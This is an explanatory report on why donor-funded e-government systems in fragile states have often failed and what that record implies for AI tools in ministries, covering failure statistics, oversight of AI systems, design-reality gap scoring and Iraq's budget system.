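# Lessons from failed donor-funded e-government projects for deploying AI in fragile states

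## Fragile states, aid-funded systems and the AI now arriving

An e-government system is software that a public body uses to do its work or serve citizens, such as a payroll, a budget ledger, an identity register or a store of health records. In poor and war-damaged countries, foreign governments, development banks and charities have paid for much of this software since the 1990s. Officials never used some of these systems, and others stopped running soon after the funding ended. Many of the same funders now pay for artificial intelligence in the same ministries, and the old projects are the closest available record of what happens when outsiders build systems that local people must later run.

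### Which countries count as fragile

A fragile state is a country whose government has weak capacity or legitimacy, or faces conflict. No treaty defines the term, and the two organisations whose classifications donors use most often define it differently.

The World Bank kept a single yearly list of fragile states until June 2026. It now publishes a conflict list and an institutional list, under rules set out in *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026). A country goes on the conflict list when at least 20 percent of its people live in areas with elevated deaths from political violence. Twenty-four countries met that test for the year to May 2026. The Bank takes its death counts from ACLED, a public database of violent events, so anyone can repeat the count. The institutional list covers countries that are poor enough to use IDA, the Bank's fund for its poorest members, and that score below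 3.0 on the Bank's own rating of policies and institutions, which runs from 1 to 6. A country can be on both lists.

The split fits a change in the Bank's thinking. The World Bank's *A WBG Strategy for Engaging in FCV Settings (2026-2030)* (2026) promises to spot trouble earlier and observes that conflict now strikes countries at all income levels. The split also helps anyone buying software, because the old single list included both Ukraine, for the war, and Tuvalu, for its institutions. A payroll system in Kyiv has to survive missile strikes, while one in Tuvalu is more likely to suffer because the ministry has too few people to run it.

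The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, defines fragility more broadly, as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity, in the state or in communities, to cope with that risk. It starts with 56 indicators in six groups: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal. Its analysts use principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted mix of indicators that captures most of the difference between countries. They apply it once within each group and then once across the groups, to give each of 177 countries and territories a single score. A score of −1.18 or lower counts as high fragility, and −2.7 or lower as extreme.

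By that measure, 43 countries and territories face high fragility and 18 face extreme fragility, according to the OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025). These 61 hold a quarter of the world's people and 72 percent of its extreme poor. The scores are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. The OECD sets the cut-offs at natural gaps in the data, so they can move between editions. It fills missing values using the 15 most similar countries and accepts figures as old as 2012. A small difference between two countries' scores therefore means little.

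The OECD has stopped using "fragile" as a label for a country. Its *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) describes the old term in the foreword as a "politically insensitive and binary label" and argues that every country is fragile to some degree. This criticism of the word is fair, but donors still need to know where a ministry is likely to struggle, and "fragile state" remains the usual term for such places.

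Fragility also tends to last. The World Bank's *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* reports that nearly three-quarters of the economies on the Bank's list at the time of writing had been there for more than a decade. A system built on a four-year grant will probably spend its whole life in a fragile state, so it is a mistake to count on conditions improving before the grant ends.

### From donor to ministry

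A typical project involves four parties. The donor is the government, development bank, UN body, foundation or company that pays for a project in another country. The implementer is the consulting firm, charity or agency that the donor pays to carry it out. The supplier is the company that provides the software, the AI model or the hosting. The ministry is supposed to own the result.

Suppose a donor pays for a new payroll system in a ministry of finance with a four-year grant. At each stage, different people usually control the money, hold the passwords and know how the system works.

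| Stage | Money | Passwords | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor approves the project | Donor | None yet | The consultants who drafted the proposal |
| Implementer designs and buys | Implementer, out of the grant | Implementer's project team | Implementer knows the specification; ministry clerks know how people really get paid |
| Supplier builds and maintains | Supplier, through licence and maintenance fees | Supplier's engineers hold the administrator accounts; clerks get ordinary logins | Supplier knows the code and its faults |
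| Ministry takes over | The ministry's own budget, if anyone has put in a line for it | The ministry, if the supplier gives up the administrator accounts | A few trained officials, for as long as they stay |

The ministry gets real control only in the last row of the table, and each entry there depends on arrangements made years earlier. The clerks' knowledge matters most at the design stage, when the specification can still change, but at that stage they control neither the money nor the passwords.

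Little aid to fragile states goes through their own governments and charities. Donors sent $92 billion to the 61 countries with high or extreme fragility in 2023, according to the OECD's *The state of responses to crises and fragility*. Governments in the OECD's donor committee gave $70.1 billion of that, of which $6.3 billion went through national and local governments and charities based in the recipient countries. These figures cover all aid, including food and medicine, so they do not show how much funding for software projects is handled locally. They also predate recent cuts, including the US aid freeze of 2025.

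Development banks work differently on paper. They give or lend money to the government, which signs the contracts itself, often through a project unit of temporary staff. The World Bank's $50 million digital grant to Sierra Leone in January 2023, for example, was made to the government. Under this arrangement the contracts are in the ministry's name, but the unit may end up holding the passwords and knowledge, and it closes when the project ends.

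AI can add a fifth party, the model's developer. Many tools use a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company and is reached over the internet. When a clerk types a question, the supplier's application sends it abroad, usually with some background text, and returns the model's answer. The developer charges by the amount of text, so the bill grows with use and continues for as long as the tool is used. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and the record of the exchange may be stored in the supplier's account, where no official can reach it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers, can run day to day without the developer's involvement, but someone local must then maintain the machines or pay someone else to do it.

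### Oversight and its five parts

Oversight is the ability of local officials, auditors, courts and users to see what a system does, judge it, correct it, stop it and hold someone accountable for it. In practice, people may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an auditor may have every record of a system's medical advice but be unable to tell whether the advice was sound.

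A ministry can see what a system is doing only if its own staff can currently open the log, the stored record of what went into the system, what came out, which version was running and who acted on the result. A monthly summary from the supplier isn't enough, because the supplier chose what went into it.

Judging an AI system's answers requires someone who knows both the subject and the language. An office that uses a language model to answer questions in Krio, for example, needs someone on staff who can tell how many of last week's answers were wrong. Payroll software is easier to check because it gives the same sum every time for the same entries, and an auditor with a calculator can catch a mistake. A language model composes its answers from learned patterns, may answer the same question differently on another day, and writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

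When the rule for a benefit changes, it matters who updates the system and how soon. In older software, an official with the right login could edit a table of rates. A language model may have no such table, so someone has to change its instructions, the documents it draws on or the model itself, and then test whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else.

Two further questions are who can turn the system off immediately without calling anyone abroad, and what staff will use the next morning. The second is harder, because once the paper forms are gone and the clerks who knew them have retired, a ministry may keep a faulty system running because it has nothing to go back to.

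The last part is answerability. If the system wrongly cuts off a widow's pension, a named official must have to reply to her, and someone must be able to force that official to correct the error. Software cannot be answerable. In a project with a donor, an implementer, a supplier and a model developer, each can blame the next, and all four may be outside the reach of the country's courts.

### The AI that governments and donors are putting in

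Most governments now use some AI. In September 2026 World Bank researchers published a survey of governments in 60 economies, summarised in the Bank's *How are governments using AI?*. They found that individual officials using AI for odd jobs, such as summarising a document, made up 44 percent of governments' internal use. The pattern was stronger in poorer countries. No ministry designed this use, so there is probably no official log of it and no good answer to the first of the five questions.

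Chatbots, document search and clinical advice tools are among the main kinds of AI system that ministries and donors deliberately set up. Chatbots answer questions from citizens or staff in ordinary language. Examples include Nigeria's GovGuide, a ministry chatbot in Sierra Leone, and an assistant that Uganda's government built to answer staff questions about human resources. Document search finds the relevant passages in a large body of text and often drafts an answer from them. Burkina Faso has an assistant that does this for its laws. Clinical advice tools suggest to a nurse or community health worker what an illness might be and when to refer the patient.

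Scoring systems learn from past cases to give each person or household a score, which officials then act on. The Philippines scores taxpayers for the risk that they under-declare their income, and a welfare agency can use the same technique to decide who gets a cash transfer. Someone who receives a bad chatbot answer can at least read and doubt it, but someone whose score falls just below the cutoff may never learn that they were scored.

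Some uses fit none of these categories. The Democratic Republic of Congo uses AI to help mark state examinations, so automated judgement affects every candidate.

The Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expects the figure to grow, but he also said that savings from AI cannot replace the billions that governments have cut from global health. In the foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Bill Gates makes the case for the spending by describing a community health worker he met in Mwulire, Rwanda, who must often decide without tests or a doctor whether a child's fever is dangerous. He writes that her phone could help her recognise the pattern and know when to refer the child. Gates is describing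 what is possible, and the results are still to come.

The best-known clinic project, Horizon 1000, also begins in Rwanda. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, launched it with $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). That averages about $50,000 a clinic. The foundation has separately pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. OpenAI is a partner in Horizon 1000 and also sells the kind of model such tools run on. A donor would normally press a supplier on price and terms, which is harder when one company has an interest on both sides.

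Sierra Leone is at an earlier stage. *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (Premier Media, 2026) reports that the communications ministry held a three-day consultation in May 2026 on a national AI strategy, which it is preparing with the World Bank. The government chose to assess the country's readiness before drafting anything. It had reason to do so, because official figures suggest that around 60 percent of the population does not use telecommunications services, which limits what any chatbot for citizens can do. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026* (2026), the country ranks 185th of 193 on the UN's human development index and receives $58.80 of aid per person. That is roughly $500 million for a population of 8.6 million.

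The World Bank's last single list, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, had 38 entries and applied until June 2026. It included Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Burkina Faso, all because of conflict, but not Rwanda, Sierra Leone or Uganda. By the OECD's measure, however, Rwanda moved into the high-fragility group in 2025, mainly because its societal and political scores got worse. Sierra Leone is probably also among the 61 countries with high or extreme fragility, judging by an index from the advisory organisation TrustWorks that draws on earlier OECD ratings, since only Benin, Honduras and Lesotho improved enough to leave those two categories in 2025. Sierra Leone's vice president, Mohamed Juldeh Jalloh, spoke for fragile countries at the Bank's Fragility Forum in June 2026 (Kef, 2026).

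The disagreement over whether Rwanda is fragile affects what other countries can learn from Horizon 1000. If Rwanda's ministries are as capable as its absence from the World Bank's list suggests, they may well manage to read logs and correct errors. The OECD's low scores for politics and society bear more on whether a patient or a journalist can hold anyone accountable for a mistake. Good results in Rwandan clinics would therefore be weak evidence that similar projects would work in eastern Congo, where the state is weaker and there is a war.

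The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, is the fullest official account of what poorer countries should do with AI. Its framework is "adopt, adapt, advance". Adopting means using existing tools, and the Bank recommends starting there. Adapting means fitting a tool to local languages, institutions and data, which the Bank expects to bring the largest benefits. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which few countries can afford. The Bank is especially hopeful about "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work by text message, voice call or basic phone where power and internet access are poor.

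The report is optimistic, but in places its evidence is narrower than its claims. The Bank's economists suggest that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Yet they attribute the gains visible so far in public services largely to predictive algorithms, such as those that improve weather forecasts for farmers, and these gains are little guide to how a chatbot would perform in a health ministry. They also expect AI to work best where infrastructure is reliable, institutions are strong and data exist in local languages, conditions that fragile states largely lack. In the survey of 60 economies, 58 percent of low-income governments named the lack of AI policies and guidelines as a constraint.

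For a ministry, the most important warning from the Bank's economists is about dependence. A few companies in a few countries control the most advanced models, chips and data centres. The economists advise governments to make sure that national systems can work with several platforms and providers, so that they don't depend on any single supplier. Following their advice to adapt AI tools can make this harder. If a ministry spends two years fitting a tool to its own forms and languages and keeps that work in one company's account, every improvement makes it more expensive to switch suppliers.

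## How often aid-funded government IT projects fail

The most quoted figure comes from Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries at the University of Manchester. He estimated that about 35 percent of e-government projects in these countries are total failures, 50 percent are partial failures and 15 percent are successes. A total failure is never used or is abandoned immediately. A partial failure misses its main goals or has serious unwanted effects. A success meets the main goals of most of the groups involved without such effects.

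Those percentages date from 2003 and are usually cited without a sample size. The World Bank's records of its own projects cover more cases and look better, mainly because the Bank measures something different.

### Where Heeks's estimate came from

Heeks (1998), in *Information Technology, Government and Development*, first offered a "guesstimate" that up to 80 percent of public-sector IT applications fail in some way. He included two kinds of failure that matter a great deal for aid. In a sustainability failure, a system works for a while and then stops, for example when the donor or the consultants leave. In a replication failure, a pilot works but nobody manages to repeat it on a larger scale.

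In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* (2002), Heeks inferred that most projects in poorer countries fail, based on surveys of rich countries, where a fifth to a quarter of projects failed totally. The inference is reasonable, since a ministry with fewer engineers and less money is unlikely to do better, but the surveys did not cover poor countries.

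Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) later gave the split of 35, 50 and 15 percent. The way others cite the split leaves unclear how many projects it covers. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero describes it as survey data and mentions "the many sampled projects" without giving a number. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), a book chapter, repeats the percentages with their definitions and treats them as an estimate.

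Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, reports a survey of 11 African projects, of which two failed totally, nine failed partially and none succeeded. Eleven projects are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If 15 percent of African projects succeeded, a random sample of 11 would contain no successes about one time in six, and if 24 percent succeeded, about one time in twenty. A random sample is also hard to draw when nobody keeps a full list of projects.

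Heeks cited other small studies alongside his own. A 1992 review of World Bank technology projects in African governments found that almost all were partial failures, often because they did not last. A study of computerised personnel records in three African governments found that all three systems missed their stated objectives. Heeks wrote that the evidence base was "not strong" and urgently needed strengthening, and he complained that even aid donors rarely seemed to publish evaluations. But he noted that all the evidence pointed in the same direction.

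### The World Bank's version of the figure

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* gives similar numbers for public-sector technology projects: about 30 percent fail totally, 50 to 60 percent fail partially and fewer than 20 percent succeed. The report says the evidence is limited. Its footnote cites the Standish Group, an American firm that surveys IT projects, and a 2008 work by Heeks. Because the Bank's figures partly depend on Heeks's work, they can't confirm his estimate.

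The Standish data also seem to have shaped the figure. A chart beside it shows that 13 percent of public-sector technology projects above $6 million succeeded between 2010 and 2014. The other two slices, 58 and 29 percent, fit the Bank's ranges for partial and total failure almost exactly.

The definitions differ as well. The Bank's definition of total failure covers projects that the people running them abandon before completion, and its description of partial failure includes large overruns of time and budget. Heeks's definitions don't mention budgets, and he also counts a finished system that nobody uses as a total failure, such as a payroll system that is delivered on time but that the clerks never open. The Bank's wording has no obvious category for such a system.

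Later writers dropped the Bank's warning. *Digital government isn't working in the developing world* (Fakhoury, 2018) presented the same percentages as fact and applied them to digital government projects everywhere. A reader who sees these percentages in a Bank report, a magazine article and an academic paper may think three separate studies found them.

### What the project records show

The World Bank's own lending records avoid one weakness of case studies, which is that researchers choose which projects to write about. The Bank reviewed roughly 530 of its IT projects from 1995 to 2015 and found that 27 percent were rated moderately unsatisfactory or worse, about the same share as for all Bank projects. But only 35 percent of the IT projects were rated satisfactory or better, compared with 56 percent of all projects.

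World Bank staff produce these ratings themselves, as the Bank acknowledges in a note on the same data, which covers more than 100 countries. In the Bank's *Has e-government improved governance?*, governance specialist Zahid Hasnain rounded 27 percent up to "almost a third".

Hasnain also reports that projects did better in countries with stronger government institutions, even after controlling for income. None of these reviews gives a separate failure rate for fragile states, so this is the closest available evidence. It suggests that projects in fragile states do worse than the averages, but it doesn't show how much worse.

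The most detailed records concern financial management information systems (FMIS), the software governments use to budget, pay and keep accounts. *Financial Management Information Systems* (Dener, Watkins and Dorotinsky, 2011) covers 87 FMIS projects that the World Bank had financed in 51 countries since 1984, at a total cost of over $2.2 billion. By August 2010, 55 were complete. The team worked from the Bank's files and checked more than 80 percent of the project data with the staff who had run the projects. They did not survey the governments that received the systems, and suggested that future studies do so.

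In 61 percent of projects, the World Bank rated both its own performance and the borrower's as satisfactory or better. These ratings measure how well the two sides did their jobs during the project, not whether the treasury still uses the software. The study is also old. The World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)* page lists 146 completed projects, so most of them ended after the study appeared.

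A later review by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found worse results for FMIS projects in countries poor enough to use IDA. Of the projects it rated in fiscal years 2008 to 2017, 46.7 percent were moderately satisfactory or better, down from 62.5 percent over the previous 25 years. The evaluators attributed the decline partly to the Bank's move into poorer countries with weaker administrations, and suggested that widening the use of an existing system may be harder than installing one.

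The fall in the share of good results may also be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of 1/15 in the later group and 1/24 in the earlier one, so the evaluators may have rated as few as 15 later projects and 24 earlier ones. In samples this small, 7 good results out of 15 are not clearly worse than 15 out of 24.

The same evaluators also checked whether the systems worked. Of 44 projects from the later period, 32 percent had produced a fully or partially operational system, 50 percent had one that ran only as a pilot or with reduced scope, and 18 percent had nothing in operation. The shares for the earlier period were nearly the same.

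Even a working financial management information system (FMIS) may handle only a small part of government spending. The evaluators found this in Ghana, Liberia, Malawi, Sierra Leone and Zambia, where the systems were costly. In Ghana, for example, officials paid wages and salaries outside the system, although later data suggest that the government has since fixed this. The software in these countries was complete and ran on the same technology as in Indonesia and Kazakhstan, where it covered much of the budget.

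Malawi's system would have counted as a success in a tally of installed systems, but such gaps proved expensive there. Officials could issue purchase orders and cheques outside the system, and unpaid bills reached an estimated 9.2 percent of GDP in 2014. Weak controls also contributed to the theft of about $32 million. Auditors later found that someone had changed the firewall to allow any outside connection and had switched off the password controls.

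Two World Bank evaluators, Hashim and Piatti-Fünfkirchen, tried to explain such results in *Lessons from reforming financial management information systems* (2018), drawing on five field evaluations and the completion reports of other projects. They acknowledge that five cases cannot represent every region, so they checked whether the findings agreed with project files and published research. Across countries, they found that a small number of large payments makes up most of a government's budget, so a system that handles only those payments would control most of the money.

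| Source | Projects | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeks, 2003 estimate | E-government in developing countries, number unclear | Use, goals and unwanted effects | 35% total failure, 50% partial failure, 15% success |
| Heeks, African survey | 11 | The same | 2 total failures, 9 partial failures, no successes |
| World Bank, 2016 estimate | Standish reports and Heeks's 2008 work | Completion, time, budget and goals | About 30% total failure, 50–60% partial failure, under 20% success |
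| World Bank, own IT projects, 1995–2015 | About 530 | The Bank's own rating | 27% moderately unsatisfactory or worse, 35% satisfactory or better |
| Dener and colleagues, 2011 | FMIS projects since 1984 | Performance of the Bank and the borrower | 61% satisfactory or better |
| World Bank evaluation group, 2008–17 | FMIS projects in IDA countries, perhaps 15 | Evaluators' rating | 46.7% moderately satisfactory or better |
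| World Bank evaluation group, 2008–17 | 44 FMIS projects in IDA countries | Whether the system runs | 32% fully or partially, 50% as a pilot or with reduced scope, 18% not at all |

### Why projects fail

*E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021, *African Journal of Information and Communication*) has the longest published list of causes, with 181 root causes grouped under 18 factors. The researchers searched six online libraries, kept 64 of the 86 studies they found, and drew the 18 factors from them. They then read further articles on each factor and sorted its root causes under seven kinds of design–reality gap, Heeks's term for the difference between what a design assumes and the actual conditions where people will use it. Poorly worked-out requirements had the most root causes (22), followed by weak project management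 (19) and missing features (16).

These numbers count the different explanations the researchers found in print, not the projects that failed for each reason, so they don't reliably rank the causes of failure. The researchers suggest that the factors with the most root causes probably need the most attention, but a topic that many people have written about gets a longer list of causes. The team read five extra articles on requirements, for example, but only one on the involvement of top managers. A single general study of information system failures also supports 15 of the 18 factors, so much of the list would probably apply to rich countries too.

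The most important causes of failure in aid projects fall into four groups, the largest of which is misfit with local conditions. Bangladesh's police set up an online system for citizens to ask for help, but it required a valid signature, which citizens had no way to give online. In southern Africa, a municipal land licensing system went unused, largely because powerful people were profiting from the old way of handling licences. Better research would have caught the signature problem, but research alone would not have helped the licensing system, because the people with power wanted it to fail.

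The review covers dependence on suppliers under headings such as contract shortcomings and inappropriate technology. Tanzania's National Health Insurance Fund accepted a claims system that lacked critical features, so staff had to do some steps by hand and the fund had to start another project to repair the first. Heeks thought such problems were especially acute in Africa, where suppliers usually know far more than the officials who buy from them and can sometimes dictate what a ministry gets.

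None of the 18 factors covers pilots that never expand. The evidence for this cause comes mostly from the FMIS records, in which half the systems ran only as pilots or with reduced scope. That half may include both trials that nobody expanded and full projects that shrank.

The 18 factors also barely cover a lack of money or staff after the project. The heading for staff and skills mostly concerns the team that builds the system. But the problem does appear in individual cases. In South Africa's North-West Province, the central government put touch-screen kiosks in remote villages, and people liked them at first. Nobody updated the content or added anything local, so people stopped using the kiosks, and the government removed them within a year. Researchers tend to study projects while they are running or soon after, so they probably miss many systems that fail after funding ends.

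### How far to trust the numbers

The best-known estimates, by Heeks, are based on projects from the 1990s and early 2000s, before most people in poor countries had a mobile phone. Masiero notes that newer data on failure rates are lacking. She argues that fewer projects now end up unfinished or unused, but many work as designed and still don't deliver the intended benefits. Her example is a system for managing food ration cards in the Indian state of Kerala, where she carried out 126 interviews. Many people used the system, but the project missed its objectives.

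Judgements also change with time. Around 2008, the University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* classed the British health service's £12.4 billion IT programme as a partial failure, but warned that people might call it a success three, five or ten years later. Judgements of aid projects often shift the other way, towards failure, because evaluators finish their work around the time the funding ends. Donors can also change a project's goals while it is under way. The World Bank cut the scope of Iraq's budget system project in 2021 and again in 2024, so evaluators had to split their assessment of it, according to the Bank's *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review*.

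Government IT projects often fail in rich countries too. In a Standish survey of American IT projects, which the World Bank cites, only 18 percent of government projects succeeded, compared with 27 percent in manufacturing and 59 percent in retail. Heeks's figure for developing countries, 15 percent, is close to the American government figure. The two surveys used different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to blame poverty or aid for the whole problem. A rich government, however, usually has the money and staff to try again after a failure.

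The choice of cases to study can make failure look more or less common than it is. Spectacular failures make better articles than working tax portals, and searching for "project failure" favours projects that failed. But donors rarely publish reports on their worst projects, as Heeks complained, so those may never reach the literature. The Bank's records are better for estimating failure rates because they include routine projects as well as dramatic ones, but Bank staff have some reason to judge their own projects generously.

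These figures suggest that an ordinary FMIS project in a poor country has roughly a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing in operation and a one-in-two chance of producing a system that does much less than planned. Heeks's estimate of 35 percent total failure is a plausible upper figure. Planners in fragile states should lean towards it, because weaker institutions are associated with worse results.

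### Whether the record applies to AI

The projects in these counts were mostly for ledgers, payrolls, portals and registers. Whether their failure rates apply to AI projects depends on how much the type of software contributed to the failures.

A ministry that could not keep engineers for its budget system will struggle to keep people who can test a language model. The same donors are paying for AI projects, often through the same kinds of contract and with grants of similar length. Sierra Leone, one of the countries where a financial management information system controlled only a small part of the budget, is now preparing an AI strategy with the World Bank. The bill for a hosted model also grows with use, so the end of a grant can stop an AI tool faster than it would stop a payroll system that runs on the ministry's own machines.

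But some AI tools avoid problems that ruined older projects. They can be started cheaply and on a small scale, whereas the 1992 review of African projects found that ambitious or complex ones were the most likely to fail. The Standish data show a similar pattern. Many AI tools also need less typed data. An FMIS can't control spending unless officials put nearly every large payment through it, but a clinical advice tool can help one nurse even if no other nurse in the district uses it. Scoring systems don't share this advantage. If a welfare office's past records leave out remote villages, the scores will be least reliable for the people who live there.

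Savings on staff are a weaker argument. Heeks calculated in 2003 that public wages in Africa could be a tenth of Western levels or less, while computing cost two to three times as much. On those figures, a computer that replaces a clerk's work is 20 to 30 times harder to justify on cost than in a rich country. Prices have changed a lot since then, and a chatbot on a phone that someone already owns costs far less than a new office network. But a ministry should still do the calculation with local wages before accepting a business case that a consultant wrote for a richer country.

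The old record is probably too optimistic for AI in one respect, because failures in older systems were often easier to notice. When a payroll system breaks down, teachers don't get paid, and they complain. Governments can make good use of such complaints. The World Bank reports that after Nairobi's water company introduced a digital complaint system in 2013, complaints rose from about 400 to 3,000 a month and the share resolved rose from 46 to 94 percent. Citizens can easily tell when a tap is dry, but the Bank notes that they find it much harder to judge the quality of schooling or medical treatment, or to work out what caused a bad result.

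Many AI tools do that kind of work. A wrong answer about a child's fever can be as fluent as a right one, and if the child gets worse, the mother may blame the illness or the clinic. Health workers might use the tool every day and like it, so it would pass for a success in any survey of use. The closest match in the older record is the failures Masiero described, in which a system works but doesn't achieve its purpose. Those failures are also the most likely to be missing from the counts.

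An AI system can also change after it has been evaluated. If the developer of a hosted model replaces it, the new version may handle a local language or a national treatment guideline differently, and a good rating from the end of the grant would then describe a version no longer in use. Donors who want to know whether their AI projects succeed will have to pay for someone to rerun the same test questions after the grant ends, on whatever version is then running.

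## Checking whether the design fits the place

Poor fit with local conditions is the largest group of causes behind failed aid-funded systems, and a buyer can check for it before signing anything. Richard Heeks devised a scoring exercise for this. It needs no software, only people who know how the office really works and feel free to say so.

### Seven gaps and one score

Heeks (2003), in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, argues that the risk of failure grows with the design–reality gap. He divides the gap into seven dimensions:

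- **Information:** the data the system needs, against the data the office holds.
- **Technology:** the equipment, power and connections it needs, against what works on an ordinary day.
- **Processes:** the steps the software expects, against the steps staff follow.
- **Objectives and values:** what the designers think people want, against what those people stand to gain or lose.
- **Staffing and skills:** the people needed to run and check the system, against those on the payroll.
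- **Management systems and structures:** the chain of responsibility it presumes, against the existing one.
- **Other resources:** mainly money and time.

In a step-by-step guide from the same year, Heeks asks a team to write down, for each dimension, what the design assumes and what is true today, then score the difference from 0 to 10. Zero means that design and reality match, 5 that they differ to some degree, and 10 that they differ completely. The total runs from 0 to 70.

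| Total | Heeks's reading |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | The project may well succeed |
| 15–28 | It might fail partially |
| 29–42 | It might fail totally, and could well fail partially |
| 43–56 | It may well fail |
| 57–70 | It will almost certainly fail unless someone closes the gaps |

The five bands divide the 70 points equally, so they are a rule of thumb and not a forecast fitted to past projects. The total also gives every dimension the same weight. A chatbot that scores 10 on skills, because nobody in the ministry can judge its answers, and 2 on each of the others totals 22 and lands in the second-best band, even though it would be unsafe to launch. It therefore makes sense to look at the highest single score before the total.

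Who gives the scores matters as much as the arithmetic. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, used the method halfway through a land records project in an Ethiopian city, with data from four groups that had a stake in it. The system had made land information quicker to find, but some public servants still bypassed it for personal gain. The gaps in management, staffing and people's objectives were serious, and larger than those in the technical parts. A supplier scoring its own product would probably have looked hardest at the technical parts. If a director scores skills at 3 and the clerks score them at 8, the disagreement is worth discussing before anyone averages the scores.

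A system that changes nothing scores zero and is useless, so every worthwhile project has some gap, and the team has to decide how much change the office can absorb at once. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large Indian systems, calls the gap analysis useful but inadequate for systems this complex, and adds a study of who supplies a system and who demands it. The criticism is fair, because the gap analysis shows where a design will run into trouble, but the team has to find out separately who wants the project to fail.

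### A benefits chatbot, scored twice

In this invented example, a ministry of social affairs wants a chatbot to advise people on benefits. Its records are scanned paper, its claimants speak three local languages, and its district offices have four hours of power a day. The supplier proposes a public chatbot that runs on a hosted model, answers by text and voice in all three languages at any hour, and reads each claimant's file to tell them what they are owed. The scores below are also invented, but a real team would work the same way.

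| Dimension | The first design assumes | The ministry has | First score | Score after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Readable files and one current set of rules | Blurred scans, and circulars that contradict each other | 9 | 4 |
| Technology | Constant power and claimants with smartphones | Four hours of power and mostly basic phones | 8 | 2 |
| Processes | Claimants check their entitlement, then apply | A clerk interviews them and asks for a letter from the village head | 7 | 2 |
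| Objectives and values | Everyone wants claimants to know the rules | Some clerks take small payments for explaining them | 7 | 5 |
| Staffing and skills | Staff who can test answers in three languages | One IT officer, who speaks one of them | 9 | 4 |
| Management | A unit that answers for wrong advice | No such unit | 7 | 3 |
| Other resources | Money for a bill that grows with use | A two-year grant and no budget line | 8 | 3 |
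| **Total** | | | **55** | **23** |

The project's total of 55 is two points below the worst band, and by Heeks's reading the project may well fail. A different design can lower nearly all of the individual scores, whereas more training would lower one of them a little.

In the redesign, the legal office first puts the current rules into one dated document. When the power is on at headquarters, an officer uses the model to draft answers to the hundred questions clerks hear most often. Two benefits officers check every draft against the rules, and a head of department signs the final set, as she already does with circulars. Staff who speak each language then record the answers aloud, and clerks play the recordings on ordinary phones. Claimants never talk to the model, and staff never enter personal files into it.

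Whether a design fits a place can depend on details such as how much power it uses. A laptop with a 60 watt-hour battery lasts six hours at 10 watts, roughly the load of reading documents, but only an hour and a half if running a model draws 40 watts. A design that puts an open-weight model on a laptop in every district office so that it works offline could therefore run out of power by mid-morning, while a phone playing a sound file lasts all day.

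The second total is 23, which still means the project might fail partially. The largest remaining gap is in objectives, since clerks who sell explanations will be slow to play free ones. The ministry could broadcast the recordings on local radio, where clerks can't hold them back. The redesign can explain the rules, but it gives up telling a widow what she herself is owed, because that would take accurate records, which the ministry doesn't have yet.

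Heeks describes three typical sources of gaps between a system's design and the place where it is used, and an imported AI tool can easily have all three. Designers assume an office is orderly when it is political, borrow from private companies to build systems for governments, and work in rich countries on systems for poor ones. Heeks recommends letting local staff improvise, changing the system as they learn what fits, which requires that they have the right and the skill to change it.

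### Iraq's budget system

The most expensive way to discover a gap between a design and its setting is to build the system first. Looters had stripped and burned Iraq's finance ministry in 2003, and its staff had no computers. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government, wanted a modern financial management information system (FMIS) to control the budget. In July 2003 the American aid agency USAID hired BearingPoint, a consulting firm, under a broad economic reform contract worth about $80 million, of which the budget system was a small part. The following month the Authority approved a task order requiring the system to be running by 1 January 2004.

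A team from the International Monetary Fund advised the Americans that year to formally analyze requirements before automating anything, but they went ahead without doing so. *Efforts to Implement a Financial-Management Information System in Iraq* (2008), an audit by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), concludes that nobody ever identified what the Iraqi government needed. USAID attributed this to a policy decision by the occupation authority, which later American offices kept in place. BearingPoint wrote a design document in 2005, but reviewers from the Fund and the World Bank agreed that it lacked adequate information on how Iraqi offices worked, how the system would support that work, and what would have to change.

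Iraq's accounts mixed cash and accrual methods in their own way, and an American embassy official told the auditors that the accounts did not fit the new system easily. Iraq's Board of Supreme Audit made the same complaint about business processes.

By USAID's account, the system had 56 workstations covering 85 percent of the Iraqi budget by August 2005, and 112 of a planned 182 workstations by 2007. The software could process vouchers and payments and produce reports, but it was hard to use. The workstations needed electricity, which was unreliable, and a satellite link, which was cut off whenever the government failed to pay the fees. Many of the clerks BearingPoint had trained fled the country, and the finance ministry was slow to give their replacements access. Staff typed in records one at a time, with thousands of records in some ministries, and the summary each ministry got back was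 too coarse to manage with.

The ministries of defence and interior had their own systems, which could not pass data to the new one, so their clerks entered everything twice. The separation was partly deliberate. USAID officials said the occupation authority had told them to leave those two ministries out.

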